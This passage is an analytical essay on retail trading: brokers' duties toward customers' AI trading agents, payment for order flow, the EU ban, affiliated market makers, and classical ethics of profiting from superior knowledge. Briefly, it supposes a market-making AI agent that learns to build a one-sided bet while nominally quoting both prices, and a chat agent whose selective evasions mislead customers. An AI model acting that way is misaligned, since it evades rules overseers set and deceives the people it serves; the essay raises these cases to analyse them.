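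Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* classes these accounts as self-directed. This matters because Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker makes a recommendation. If the customer's own agent picks the share, the broker can say that it recommended nothing. That argument is persuasive when a customer connects an outside model that Robinhood has never seen, but weaker for the ready-made agents that Robinhood began offering in September. If one of those suggests a particular share, a regulator could reasonably treat the suggestion as the broker's.

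Robinhood says it does not monitor customers' agents, but it also advertises that if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can see exactly what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. A broker with those records could find it difficult to argue that it had no way of noticing an agent that kept making the same costly mistake.

A disclaimer can settle who bears an ordinary trading loss, but it can't remove a broker's legal duties. The Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement in which a customer gives up the protection of the act or of FINRA's rules. The duty of best execution covers how a broker handles an order after receiving it, so it should apply whether a person or a model wrote the order. Brokers must also screen orders for obvious errors and for amounts above preset limits before sending them to a market. Those checks might catch an agent that tries to buy 100,000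 shares instead of 100, but not one that buys a poor investment.

However, the more an agent decides, the fewer decisions the broker is responsible for. In 2007 the European Commission considered a similar case, in which a client uses direct access to a market and chooses the price, venue, timing and size of a trade. The firm then meets its duty on each of those points by following the client's instructions. A customer whose agent specifies all four would have little claim to best execution, even if the customer did not know what the agent had specified.

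In June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee raised some of these problems in a letter to the SEC, led by Foster and Sherman (2026). One of its 13 questions is whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or limits any of the broker's duties, including best execution and Regulation Best Interest. Others concern when the companies that build the agents must register as brokers or advisers, what liability they have, and whether they must act in the user's best interest. The lawmakers also urged the SEC to return to the issues in its predictive-analytics proposal.

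They asked for answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public reply two weeks after that date. FINRA has discussed agents that execute trades, but its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* is written for brokerage firms that use agents in their own business, not for customers who use their own agents.

The question about developers is the hardest of these. US law treats a person in the business of advising others about securities for pay as an investment adviser. Publishers are exempt when they give everyone the same impersonal advice, which is why financial newspapers don't have to register. An agent that picks shares to suit a customer's holdings does not fit that exemption well. But a company that sells a general-purpose model for a monthly fee may not consider itself to be in the advice business. If it isn't an adviser and the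 broker has recommended nothing, nobody owes the customer loyalty in the choice of investment, even though the customer may believe the agent provides it.

A capable agent could weaken its owner's protection against dealers. Under the four-fold test, a person whose software requests quotes from ten dealers looks more like a professional who shops around and less like someone who relies on one firm. That would be fair if the agent could compare prices. The tools Robinhood lists let an agent look up quotes and preview and place orders, but none lets it choose a wholesaler or request prices from two.

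## Payment for order flow

Wholesalers fund payment for order flow (PFOF) out of the spread, so money paid to the broker can't also go toward a better price for the customer.

### How the spread is divided

In the earlier example, a customer bought 100 shares at $20.03 when the ask was $20.04 and the midpoint was $20.02. At the ask, the shares would have cost $2 more than their value at the midpoint. Ernst and Spatt (2022), in *Payment for Order Flow and Asset Choice*, estimate that a wholesaler typically pays about 20 cents for a 100-share stock order. If the midpoint rises by 0.4 cents after the trade, the $2 is divided like this:

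| Where the $2 goes | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price improvement for the customer | $1.00 |
| PFOF for the broker | $0.20 |
| The wholesaler's loss when the price rises | $0.40 |
| The wholesaler's running costs and profit | $0.40 |

The broker receives 20 cents whether the customer pays $20.03 or $20.035. If wholesalers raised the payment to 30 cents and cut the price improvement to 90 cents, they would earn as much as before, the broker would earn 50% more, and the customer would lose 10 cents without noticing.

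In US stocks, a broker does not usually earn more by favoring one wholesaler over another. Huang, Jorion and colleagues point out in *Who Is Minding the Store?* (2024) that all of a broker's wholesalers pay it the same rate. But the broker still earns more when that rate is higher, when customers trade more often, and when they trade whatever brings the highest payments.

*The Value of Information* (2026) cites an estimate that five large brokers received $3.1 billion in payment for order flow in 2021, with only $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion coming from stock orders and the rest from options.

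### Experiments with real orders

To measure what customers pay, Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, sent 85,000 simultaneous market orders through six accounts at five brokers. The average cost of buying shares and selling them again, excluding commissions, ranged from 0.07% in the cheapest account to 0.46% in the most expensive, or from 70 cents to $4.60 on $1,000 of shares.

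The costs differed because wholesalers systematically gave different brokers different prices for the same trade. Differences in PFOF did not explain the gap, and the payments are probably too small to do so. At Ernst and Spatt's typical rates, a broker receives about 16 cents when a customer buys and then sells $1,000 of stock, while the gap between the accounts was $3.90.

To see what happens inside each broker, Huang and colleagues used their own money to make about 150,000 trades, worth $22.4 million, from December 2021 to May 2023. They sent identical orders, each for about $100 of stock or a single share, to six brokers at the same time, and sold the stock within 30 minutes. They measured cost as the effective spread divided by the quoted spread, which in the example above is 2 cents divided by 4 cents, or 50%.

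The brokers divided orders among wholesalers in two ways. "Proportional" brokers gave each wholesaler a portion of their orders, with the stocks mixed at random. "Selective" brokers chose a wholesaler for each stock, based partly on the prices that wholesaler had given before.

| | Four proportional brokers | Two selective brokers |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the most and least expensive wholesaler, relative to the broker's average cost | 70% to 151% | 42% to 58% |
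| Saving if every order went to the previous month's cheapest wholesaler | 33% to 60% | 8% to 14% |

The average saving was 34%, which would reduce the $1 cost in the 100-share example to 66 cents. The rule uses only last month's results, so a simple agent could follow it. But the calculation assumes wholesalers would not change their prices in response. The real saving could be larger if they competed to win orders back, or smaller if the cheapest wholesaler could not offer the same prices on so many more orders.

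The proportional brokers hardly reacted to past prices and consistently sent more orders to the more expensive wholesalers. Huang and colleagues explain this with a model in which rerouting orders is costly for the broker. A wholesaler that already has a large share of orders can then charge more without losing many of them.

Competition also seems to have been weak at a broker that did react. When Jane Street began filling Robinhood's orders in early 2022, the existing wholesalers cut customers' costs by an average of 14% (the cuts ranged from 2% to 26%). If they had already been charging as little as they could, they would have had little room to cut. This is only one case, though, and something else may have changed at the same time. Dyhrberg and colleagues found no such effect in public reports that combine all brokers. Huang and colleagues reply that Jane Street started with different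 brokers at different times, which would blur the effect in combined data.

Robinhood was the most responsive broker in the experiment, even though it earned more than 80% of its revenue from PFOF around that time, according to Ernst and Spatt. A broker can therefore rely heavily on PFOF without routing orders carelessly.

Brokers may pay more attention to larger orders. An earlier study, using data that three brokers volunteered, covered a wider range of order sizes and found that brokers did respond to wholesalers' prices. But attention to large orders could make small ones more expensive. In Huang and colleagues' model, wholesalers charge less on the orders a broker watches closely and more on the others.

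A broker's prices also depend on who its customers are, because wholesalers charge more to fill orders from better informed traders. The researchers chose stocks and times at random, so their own orders carried no information at any broker. An uninformed customer can therefore pay more because the broker's other customers are better informed.

Routing orders by past performance becomes harder to judge when wholesalers' pricing agents learn from the routing. Wu and Li (2026), in *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt*, study simulated markets in which learning agents can settle on persistently wide quotes. They propose a rule that shifts a limited share of customers' orders toward tighter quotes. Before dealers quote, the venue announces how strongly it will apply the rule.

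A wide quote may reflect real risk, so Wu and Li applied the rule mainly when public data suggested that risk was low. This lowered customers' costs in low-risk conditions, compared with applying the rule at random times, for all 20 separately trained groups of dealers. The reduction averaged 0.04 of the minimum price step, or 4 cents on 100 shares if the step is one cent. Costs rose when the announcement was out of date or tighter quotes no longer brought in more orders.

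### Why options are different

A broker earns much more when a customer trades options. A stock option contract gives the right to buy or sell 100 shares at a set price, and option prices are quoted per share. Ernst and Spatt use typical prices to compare what a broker receives when a customer invests $1,000:

| | Stock | Option |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $25 | $5 |
| Shares covered | 40 | 200 |
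| PFOF per 100 shares | 20 cents | 40 cents |
| Payment to the broker | 8 cents | 80 cents |

A 20-cent difference per 100 shares would hardly matter to a broker that charged a $5 commission on each trade. But when there is no commission, the broker earns ten times as much from the option order as from the stock order for the same investment.

Customers also seem to get worse prices on options when PFOF is involved. US options must trade on an exchange, but a market maker can bring a retail order to an exchange auction and propose a price, which competitors may then improve. Some exchanges let the market maker that brought the order match any better offer. Competitors then have less reason to make one, because they may still not get the trade.

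To measure the effect of PFOF, Ernst and Spatt relied on how each exchange assigns a designated market maker to each company's options. At one exchange, for example, Citadel was the designated market maker for Walgreens options and Global Trading Systems was the one for Coca-Cola options. Another exchange had the opposite assignments. Comparing the same options on both exchanges helps separate the effect of the market maker from differences between companies and exchanges.

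For an option priced at $2, the customer's price was about 2 cents a share worse when the designated market maker paid PFOF. On one contract, the customer lost $2 and the broker received about 40 cents. The customer would have been better off paying the broker a 40-cent commission.

Ernst and Spatt calculate that this cost retail investors more than $7 billion over 26 months, compared with $2 billion to $3 billion in options PFOF. The total is less certain than the difference in price because it applies a 1% loss to all $770 billion of trades in the auctions, including some that presumably took place where the designated market maker did not pay.

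The broker's incentive to promote options matters even if every order gets a good price. Ernst and Spatt built portfolios from options that retail customers had bought, assuming the customers held them until expiry. Half of these portfolios lost more than 90% of their value. Robinhood's chief executive, Vladimir Tenev, told Congress in 2021 that his customers' results should be compared with not investing at all, rather than with the stock market's return. By that standard, holders of the losing portfolios would have done better to keep their cash.

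### Arguments for and against PFOF

The main argument for payment for order flow in stocks is that it lets brokers offer trades without commissions. A $5 commission on a $100 share purchase takes 5% of the investment, while a 20-cent payment hidden in the spread takes 0.2%. Critics can fairly respond that a visible fee is easier to compare and doesn't encourage people to trade as if trading were free. Still, a small investor who rarely trades is clearly better off with the hidden payment.

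Sylvain Thieullent, who runs a company that sells trading software, argues in *Banning payment for order flow is an EU blunder* (2026) that the incentive PFOF creates need not lead to bad results for customers, because brokers must still seek the best result for them and market makers compete to provide it. The experiments weaken this argument, since most of the brokers tested kept sending orders to expensive wholesalers despite that duty. They also weaken the argument for a ban, because if every wholesaler pays a broker the same rate, PFOF does not explain why the broker prefers an expensive one, and banning the payment might not change where it sends orders.

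Thieullent adds that PFOF supports trading in smaller companies' shares. This is less convincing because market makers pay PFOF rather than receive it. Access to retail orders may encourage them to quote prices, but a broker could provide that access without being paid.

Critics also object that diverting uninformed orders widens the displayed spread, which makes the customer's price improvement look better than it is. Ernst and Spatt answer this objection well for heavily traded stocks. More than half of the price improvement they measured, in fractions of a cent, came when the exchange spread was already at its one-cent minimum, so PFOF could not have widened it. The objection may still hold for stocks with wider spreads.

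Ernst and Spatt conclude that customers gain more from price improvement on stocks than brokers receive in PFOF, but their own averages make this doubtful. They put price improvement at 5 cents per $1,000 traded, while the broker receives 8 cents on a typical order of that size. However, their price improvement figure leaves out orders filled exactly at the midpoint, which save the customer the most.

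The case against PFOF is stronger for options, because customers appear to lose several times what brokers gain. Even if a broker used all its PFOF to reduce commissions, the savings would not cover its customers' losses.

### The EU ban

The EU has banned brokers from accepting payments from third parties for forwarding clients' orders, on the ground that disclosure can't resolve the conflict of interest. The ban has applied to cross-border business since March 2024. Germany, where commission-free brokers relied heavily on the payments, exempted domestic business until June 30, 2026.

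On July 22, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, published a notice on what brokers may do instead. A&O Shearman's *PFOF is gone, the conflict of interest isn’t* (2026) describes three workarounds that BaFin rejects:

| Workaround | Why BaFin rejects it |
|---|---|
| The market maker pays the customer, who passes the money to the broker in return for a lower fee | The broker still earns the same money from the same source |
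| Another firm stands between the broker and the market maker and collects the payment | The order still comes from a retail customer |
| A trading venue in the broker's group charges an inflated fee, and the money returns to the broker as profit | The fee is far above market levels and the venue's costs |

A broker is not allowed to accept the payment even if it gives all of it to the customer. The broker could still use the money to attract business by advertising lower costs, so it would have a reason to prefer a market maker that paid more over one that gave better prices.

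BaFin judges a payment by its source and purpose, whatever the contract calls it. Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt (2026) report in *Germany’s PFOF ban is now fully in force* that BaFin applies this test to a corporate group as a whole, so a firm cannot avoid the ban by moving a payment to another company in the group. They think BaFin's notice could become a model for other EU regulators. The notice runs until June 2029, and BaFin may revise its approach before then.

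Brokers may still fill customers' orders by trading on their own account. BaFin reasons that the broker then earns its revenue by taking market risk, not from a third party. A&O Shearman notes that this moves the conflict of interest from where the broker routes orders to how it prices them.

The new conflict can be more direct than the old one. Suppose a customer buys €1,000 of shares, and a market maker earns €1.00 on the trade and pays the broker a fixed 50 cents. If the customer's price gets 20 cents worse, the market maker earns €1.20 and the broker still gets 50 cents. If the broker sells the shares itself, it keeps the full €1.20. It gains from every cent the customer overpays, although it also loses money if the market moves against it.

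To use this model, a broker needs more capital and must show that customers consistently get the best result when it fills their orders itself. That favors big companies. Simmons & Simmons' *PFOF Ban* (2026) predicts that larger app-based brokers will continue without substantial changes but smaller firms will struggle.

Trade Republic, a large German broker, prepared early for the EU ban on payment for order flow (PFOF). heise online's *Trade Republic receives license for its own trading venue* (2026) reports that one of its subsidiaries got a license to run a trading venue in January. The broker has since rebuilt how it executes orders, and customers can pay €2 per trade to choose an exchange, according to Finance Magnates' *Trade Republic Rebuilds Trade Execution as EU Payment-for-Order-Flow Ban Takes Hold*. Trade Republic has said that PFOF makes up less than 30% of its revenue.

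It is too early to tell whether German customers get better prices under the ban, and research from before it gives no clear baseline. *Execution Quality Study*, published by the German business school WHU, found that prices in a sample of Trade Republic customers' trades were better than those on Xetra, Germany's main electronic exchange, by an average of €0.52 per €1,000. But Curvo's *Payment for order flow (PFOF)* cites research in which customers' prices were worse by an average of €1.09 per €1,000, and in 86% of cases were worse than those on even the least favorable comparable venue. Results like these depend on which broker's trades researchers use and which venues they compare them with.

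If the broker's standard price were €1.09 per €1,000 worse than an exchange's, paying the €2 charge to use the exchange would save money only on orders above about €1,835. If the standard price were better than the exchange's, paying the charge would never save money. A customer can't tell which is true without seeing both prices. A personal trading agent could compare them for the customer.

### The UK and the US

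The UK banned PFOF in 2012 but is now reconsidering the ban. Its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), announced the review in March 2026 and said it would publish any proposals "in due course", according to The TRADE's *FCA eyes potential payment for order flow shake up* (2026). The FCA wants to simplify some of its conflict-of-interest rules. Its chief executive has said that firms naturally disagree about PFOF.

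The US permits payment for order flow and relies on best execution and disclosure to protect customers. Huang and colleagues point out that new disclosure rules will require brokers to report on execution quality, including for orders of fewer than 100 shares, but not to give separate results for each wholesaler they use. The public therefore won't be able to see directly whether a broker keeps sending orders to its most expensive wholesaler.

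The EU's ban removes the direct payment but still allows a broker to earn more by giving customers worse prices, and US disclosure rules do not change what a broker earns from options. A broker could reduce the conflict of interest under either system by sending orders to whichever wholesaler had recently given customers the best prices and charging an explicit fee for the service.

### Market makers with a stake in the venue

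The conflict can remain without payment if the venue and the market maker have the same owner. *Germany tells EU to PFOF* describes how, before the ban, some German brokers sent orders to regional exchanges that owned the only market maker on their platform. No other market maker could offer those customers a better price there.

Optiver's *PFOF is going away, but the problem isn't* warned that the ban would encourage still closer ties. It described a prominent venue, with a single market maker, that was launching its own broker and would receive all of that broker's orders. The market maker would no longer need to pay for orders that the group could send it directly. Optiver is a rival market maker that wants access to these orders, but its description of the incentive is correct.

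The prediction market Kalshi also has an affiliated market maker, Kalshi Trading. In November 2025, Crystal Pelayo and six others sued the company in *Complaint—Class Action* (2025). They allege that Kalshi advertised a market in which customers bet against each other, but that its affiliate also bet against them. The suit quotes a co-founder as saying "Kalshi doesn't win when our customers lose", according to *Class Action Lawsuit Claims Kalshi Illegally Runs Online Sports Betting Platform*. A second suit, *Hallman v Kalshi complaint* (2025), likewise accuses Kalshi of playing "the house" through its affiliate.

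Luana Lopes Lara, another Kalshi co-founder, called the class action baseless. She said that Kalshi Trading works as a separate team, gets no preferential access and does not make a profit (O'Boyle, 2025, *Kalshi Co-Founder Says In-House Trading Arm ‘Not Profitable’*). She also said it accounted for less than 6% of makers' volume in sports that November, which O'Boyle calculates could be as much as $310 million.

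A small share is a reasonable defense against the comparison with a bookmaker. A bookmaker sets the odds alone, while anyone on Kalshi can offer a better price than the affiliate. But the sports figure does not cover Kalshi's quieter markets, where the affiliate may do much more of the quoting. The lack of profit is weaker evidence, because an affiliate that loses money can still benefit its owner by attracting trades on which the exchange earns fees. Official filings also describe Kalshi Trading's purpose as seeking a profit.

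The dispute has since spread to outside market makers. In October 2026, Utah sued five Kalshi companies and two firms belonging to Susquehanna, a large trading group (Tupikova, 2026, *Utah Sues Kalshi and Susquehanna Over Prediction Market Bets*). In its case, the state also treats the market makers as the house. That claim is harder to make against a firm that doesn't own the exchange, although Susquehanna owns 45% of a rival exchange, Rothera, where it makes markets.

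### The CFTC's proposed conditions

Ownership gives an exchange a reason to be lenient with its affiliate. Exchanges police trading on their own platforms, and the CFTC worries that an exchange with an affiliated trader must "investigate and, if warranted, discipline the source of its own revenue". *CFTC Rule Proposal* (O'Boyle, 2026) reports that the CFTC knows of about eight such affiliates, most commonly in prediction markets.

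The CFTC's *Conflicts and Affiliations* (2026) proposed in July that exchanges bar affiliates from trading for their own accounts unless they act as genuine market makers. The CFTC did not propose a complete ban because new exchanges often struggle to attract independent market makers before they have customers, or customers before they have quotes. An affiliate can provide those quotes until other market makers arrive.

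Davis Polk's *Vertical integrity* (2026) lists the conditions. The affiliate would have to quote prices to both buy and sell, within a maximum spread, and avoid betting on one side. An outside firm would monitor it, and the exchange would have to tell customers about the affiliate before they entered orders in each session. At each price, the affiliate's orders would be filled after everyone else's.

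Suppose the affiliate offers 500 contracts at 52 cents, and five minutes later an individual offers 100 at the same price. Someone then buys 200. If the exchange filled the earliest order first, the affiliate would sell all 200. Under the proposal, the individual would sell 100 and the affiliate would sell the other 100.

Putting the affiliate last in line protects people who post competing offers, but the buyer still pays 52 cents. When nobody else is quoting, the affiliate's place in line makes no difference, and the buyer's main protection is the maximum spread. How much that helps would depend on the maximum each exchange chose.

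The ban on one-sided bets would be hard to apply to a trading agent. Suppose other makers are bidding 49 cents and asking 51, but the affiliate's agent estimates that the contract is worth only 45. It could bid 44 and ask 50. Buyers would take its offer and sellers would ignore its bid, so the agent would build up a bet against the event while always quoting both prices. An agent trained only to make money could learn to do this without being told to take a side.

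The CFTC considered limiting the size of an affiliate's position but did not propose a limit, because even an honest market maker can end up with a large position when most customers want the same side. It asked for comments on the idea by October 5, 2026. A position limit alone would not distinguish the honest agent from the one in the example. An outside monitor would also need to check whether the agent moved its quotes to reduce or increase its position.

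## When it is wrong to profit from knowing more

A wholesaler that sells 100 shares at $20.039 instead of $20.03 probably breaks no law, and few buyers would notice the extra 90 cents. The wholesaler may still have treated the buyer badly. Philosophers were already arguing about this kind of profit in the second century BC.

### The grain merchant at Rhodes

In *De Officiis*, a book on moral duties, the Roman statesman Cicero describes a merchant who brings grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine. On the way, he has seen other grain ships heading for Rhodes. The Rhodians don't know about the other ships and will pay an enormous price for his grain. Cicero asks whether an honest man may sell to them without mentioning the ships.

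The Stoic philosopher Diogenes of Babylon and his pupil Antipater disagreed about how much a seller must tell a buyer. Diogenes held that a seller must declare whatever defects the law requires and must not misrepresent anything, but may otherwise get the best price he can. He argued that a merchant who charges no more than his competitors wrongs no one. Antipater answered that people have a duty to serve one another, and that the buyer should know everything the seller knows.

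Diogenes replied that not revealing something is different from concealing it. He said he was not revealing the nature of the gods either, although knowing that would be worth more to the buyer than knowing the price of wheat. If fellowship required people to give up every advantage, he argued, nobody could sell anything and they would have to give it away.

Cicero decides against the merchant. He agrees that silence alone is not concealment. He defines concealment as trying, for your own profit, to keep others from finding out something that it is in their interest to know. That definition covers the merchant, but it also covers a pension fund that splits a large order into small pieces so that nobody notices it, which few people would call dishonest.

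The eighteenth-century French jurist Pothier suggested a narrower rule. He reported that most writers on natural law sided with Diogenes, because the profit rewarded the merchant for arriving first and risking his cargo. But Pothier doubted that anyone could honestly charge 100 livres for grain he knew would be worth 20 in two days. His doubt applied only when the coming fall in price was large, certain and close. When an agent sells at a stale price, the fall is often nearly as certain, and it is much closer, but it usually amounts to only a cent or two on a $20 share.

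### A direct question

Pothier's discussion appears in a long note to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a case in which the buyer knew more. On the evening of February 18, 1815, Hector Organ was bargaining in New Orleans for 111 barrels of tobacco. That night three men brought news from the British fleet that the war between Britain and the United States was over. One of them had a brother with a share in the deal, and the brother told Organ early the next morning. Soon after sunrise, Organ went to the house of the seller, Francis Girault, who asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. Organ apparently said nothing about the peace and bought the tobacco for $7,544.69. The news was soon public, and tobacco rose 30% to 50%, which made Organ's purchase worth roughly $2,300 to $3,800 more.

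Chief Justice Marshall wrote that Organ had no duty to share the news. He thought such a duty would be hard to limit when both sides had equal access to the information. But neither side may say or do anything that tends to mislead the other, and the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had done so.

Girault's question makes this case harder than the one at Rhodes. The lawyer for Girault's side argued that silence in reply to a direct question amounts to a lie. Organ's lawyer answered that Organ had only got up earlier, and that Girault could have insisted on a reply.

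Customers can also ask a broker's chat agent whether there is any news. If the agent always declines to discuss news, its refusal to answer is not misleading. But if it says "nothing new" on quiet days and changes the subject on others, a trusting customer may mistake the evasion for reassurance. The agent could avoid this by refusing every time and saying that it is refusing.

### Knowledge that cost something

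Legal scholar Anthony Kronman's *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978) gives the best-known economic account of when silence is acceptable, which depends on how a person got the information. Someone who spent time or money to find it should be free to use it without telling the other side, because otherwise people would stop looking. Someone who came across it by luck would have learned it anyway, so requiring them to disclose it doesn't discourage people from looking for information.

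Later writers added a second distinction, which *Mistake in Contract* combines with the first. Productive information helps people use resources better, while redistributive information only moves money from one person to another. Society has no reason to reward anyone for seeking the second kind, so a person who deliberately acquires it should have to disclose it. Applied to trading agents, the two distinctions give these results:

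| What the agent knows | How it learned this | Main effect of using it | Is there an economic case for silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's sales will disappoint | Analysis of public data | Moves the price closer to the right value | Yes |
| A takeover is coming | A misdirected email | Moves the price closer to the right value | No |
| A price is about to change on news that is already public | A faster connection | Takes money from a slower trader | No |
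| This customer never compares prices | Analysis of past orders | Takes money from the customer | No |

An inference about a company is like the forecast the Greek philosopher Thales profited from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Money and Finance* (2018), he predicted a good olive harvest, paid a little in advance for the right to use the olive presses, and rented them out at a profit when the harvest came in. Anyone could have made that forecast, and forecasts like it help people plan.

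A lead of a few microseconds is expensive to obtain, so it easily passes Kronman's original test, but it does badly on the second because the news would reach the price almost as soon without it. Speed does more than redistribute money, though, because a market maker that can cancel stale quotes quickly can afford to charge a smaller spread. The case against speed is therefore strongest when a trader uses it to take other people's quotes. A duty to disclose would be useless in a race that lasts a few microseconds, but a market design such as a frequent batch auction can serve the same purpose by making the lead worthless.

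AI agents make it hard to distinguish information found by searching from information found by luck, because software that reads everything will find things nobody asked it to look for. A better test is whether the firm would have run the software even if it could not trade on what the software found. Suppose a broker's AI support agent learns from a chat that a customer's employer is about to lose a big contract. The broker needs a support desk anyway, so banning it from trading on what customers say there would not discourage it from running one.

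Kronman's reasoning also limits the most common defense of informed trading, which is that private information can reach the price only if somebody trades on it. That is a good reason to let an agent buy on an exchange without explaining itself. But it doesn't justify a dealer's agent charging a saver in Lyon €10,150 for a bond that other dealers were trading at €10,030, because those dealers already knew the market price and learned nothing from the extra €120.

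### Where competition justifies self-interest

The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that businesses may pursue their own interests because competition makes their selfishness useful. Bakers who each want more money, for example, end up selling better or cheaper bread. On this view, a firm may profit by making a better offer, but not by exploiting the failures that keep competition from working, such as customers' ignorance or a lack of rivals.

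Cooper, Davis and Van Vliet (2016), in *The Mysterious Ethics of High-Frequency Trading*, are much friendlier to fast traders, but their defense is also conditional. They think self-interest serves society if a market is reasonably voluntary, transparent, informationally efficient and reliable. By transparent they mean that all traders see trades and quotes in real time, and they reject dark pools for failing this condition, comparing them to poker with a marked deck. A retail buyer can see the national quote but not what other wholesalers would have charged, so the trade only partly meets the transparency condition.

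In the 100-share example, the wholesaler may reasonably try to charge $20.039 if the broker would respond by sending its next orders to a rival that charges $20.03, because the wholesaler is then taking a competitive risk. But in the order-routing experiment by Huang and colleagues, most brokers hardly reacted to wholesalers' past prices. The extra 90 cents would then come from the broker's inattention, and on Heath's view the wholesaler should not take it. A firm could ask whether its agent would quote the same price to a buyer who could see three rival offers, which the Lyon dealer's agent clearly would not do.

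A firm that may not exploit a customer's ignorance itself does not gain the right to do so by using software. One objection is that the agent owes its principal the best result it can get. Cicero reports a similar view from Hecaton of Rhodes, who thought a wise man should look after his fortune in any way the law allows, since his family, friends and country benefit too. But the agent's loyalty doesn't give it permissions that its principal lacks. Loyalty does limit the agent's generosity, because an agent that decided by itself to sell everything at the midpoint would be giving away its firm's money. The firm should set the margin, and the agent should respect it.

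Some writers think a test based on competition or efficiency is too lenient. Roncella and Ferrero (2021), in *The Ethics of Financial Market Making and Its Implications for High-Frequency Trading*, borrow Aristotle's distinction between acquiring wealth as a means to a good life and accumulating it for its own sake. They judge market making by its purpose, which is to let other people trade when they need to. This matters most when a market is under stress and nobody else will take the other side. A market maker that earns a spread on quiet days but stops trading in a crash therefore does badly by this standard, even if it never overcharges anyone.

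The scholar Steven McNamara objects that efficiency can justify sacrificing some people to improve the market for everyone else. He would add a principle of reciprocity, which is useful for testing whether a firm would accept its own trading rule from the other side. The Citadel Securities algorithms traded at once when a stale price favored the firm but waited when it favored the customer. The firm would hardly have accepted that rule from a customer. But a currency dealer that rejects requests after a price move in either direction could accept the same rule from its customers.

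### Equal information and equal access

Many people first object to such profits because one side knew more. Moore, in *What is Really Unethical About Insider Trading?*, tests this objection with the example of an antique chest in a Vermont barn. A visitor who knows the chest would sell for $2,500 in the city offers the farmer $75, and the farmer accepts. Moore thinks most people would find nothing wrong with this, partly because the visitor may have spent years learning about antiques. If they are right, fairness can't require equal information. Lying to the farmer would be different, because a lie would make him do something he would not otherwise have chosen.

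Fairness might require equal access, meaning that the other side could have learned the same thing with enough effort. The farmer could have studied antiques, but no amount of work gives an ordinary investor lawful access to a company's secrets. Moore finds this version more promising but unclear. Someone with a leaking pipe could have acquired a plumber's knowledge only by becoming a plumber, yet nobody thinks the plumber's fee is unfair. Similarly, an investor could have learned the company's secrets by becoming an executive there. Access is a matter of how much effort it takes, which varies because people specialize. Moore concludes that silence is wrong mainly when one side has a duty to look after the other, which is close to US law.

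Michael Lewis's 2014 book *Flash Boys* set off a fierce debate by describing US stock markets as "rigged" for high-frequency traders (*Ethics, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and the HFT Debate*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015). One complaint was that these firms get faster access because exchanges rent them space for computers inside the exchanges' own data centers. *Fairness in Financial Markets* (Angel and McCabe, 2012) points out that a computer a mile away is only about five microseconds slower. Exchanges also rent the space to anyone at published prices, so everyone trades under the same rules.

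A retail trader could never sensibly use that offer, but loses little without it. Based on the estimate for London shares, races to trade on stale quotes cost an individual about 10 cents on a $2,000 purchase. The size of the loss seems a better guide here to whether the profit is wrong than whether access was equal. By contrast, a wholesaler's customers can't find out, even by paying, what the firm charged other brokers' customers for the same trade a second earlier.

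Angel and McCabe also use a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules without knowing their position in society. They believe that people who didn't know whether they would be poor people, retail investors or fast traders would allow fast traders into the data center, because market making and arbitrage improve prices for everyone. This shows that such people would want market makers, but not that they would want races, since they might prefer a batch auction that kept the market makers and made the races pointless.

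### When the other side has no alternative

The writers Pothier cites thought the merchant at Rhodes owed his customers no charity because, though short of grain, they had money to buy it. The writers made an exception for people in distress, who can include retail traders.

Suppose a trader has borrowed from a broker to invest and must deposit cash within the hour, or the broker will sell everything at a loss of €1,000. The trader owns a rarely traded bond worth €10,000, and only one dealer's agent is quoting a price. Buying the bond would cost the dealer about €50 in expenses and risk, so in a competitive market the agent would bid around €9,950. The agent instead bids €9,400, and the trader willingly accepts. Neither side has lied. The trader is €400 better off than without the sale, and the dealer also gains.

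It seems wrong that the dealer took an extra €550 merely because no other dealer was there. Dealers can fairly reply that someone has to be ready to buy in an emergency, and that staying ready costs money. That justifies a bid low enough to cover the cost, perhaps well below €9,950, but not the lowest price the seller can be made to accept.

The US Congress used a similar idea when it defined unfair practices in consumer finance. According to Angel and McCabe, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The dealer's bid could meet that definition, but the missing 90 cents on 100 shares would not, at least for one buyer, because the harm is so small.

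### Consent and the poker table

Cooper and colleagues argue that people who trade in a market accept its rules, as poker players accept bluffing, and that anyone who dislikes the rules can stay away. They define a fair game as one that everybody would choose to play if they knew its rules. This definition allows bluffing but rules out a marked deck that only one player can read.

They admit that consent covers only rules that people know and reasonably understand. This excludes much of what happens to a retail order, since many people think their app connects them straight to an exchange. These investors have consented to the risk that a share will fall, but hardly to a price that depends on which broker they use.

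Cooper and colleagues extend the comparison to spoofing, in which a trader posts orders and quickly cancels them to mislead others about supply or demand. US law forbids the practice, but they see it as a bluff, because somebody might accept the order before the trader cancels it. They also think it improves markets over time, since firms replace algorithms that it misleads. They acknowledge the objection that burglary also encourages better locks, yet nobody wants to legalize it. They reply that fast traders, unlike burglars, make markets work better overall.

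Even if that is true of contests between firms, it does not apply to people. A firm can rewrite an algorithm that keeps losing, but people do not reliably learn to stop when they lose, as the persistent losses of individual options traders in India suggest.

An agent on an exchange doesn't know who is on the other side of a trade, so it can't check whether that person understands the rules. That is a good reason for not giving a personal warning, but it doesn't justify setting a trap. Cicero compares a misleading notice of a house sale to a snare, which is still a snare even if the hunter doesn't drive any animals into it. Similarly, a trader who has a five-minute bet on Bitcoin's price and pushes the price in the last ten seconds harms whoever took the other side.

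The computer scientist Michael Wellman makes a related distinction in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (2016), which ranks the possible behavior of an arbitrage agent by how aggressive it is. The mildest agent only looks for price differences between markets. The next creates or widens them by moving prices, for example through spoofing. A third invents financial products or splits up markets to produce new differences, and the most aggressive subverts markets outright. All but the mildest help to cause the mistakes they profit from, and it is predictable that someone will lose even when the agent has no information about the victims.

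The excuse that a firm knows too little about its counterparties to treat them fairly is also weaker off the exchange. Wholesalers pay for retail orders because they come from retail traders, and a firm that knows enough about its counterparties to profit from their ignorance can't use that excuse.

### Whether being an AI changes the duty

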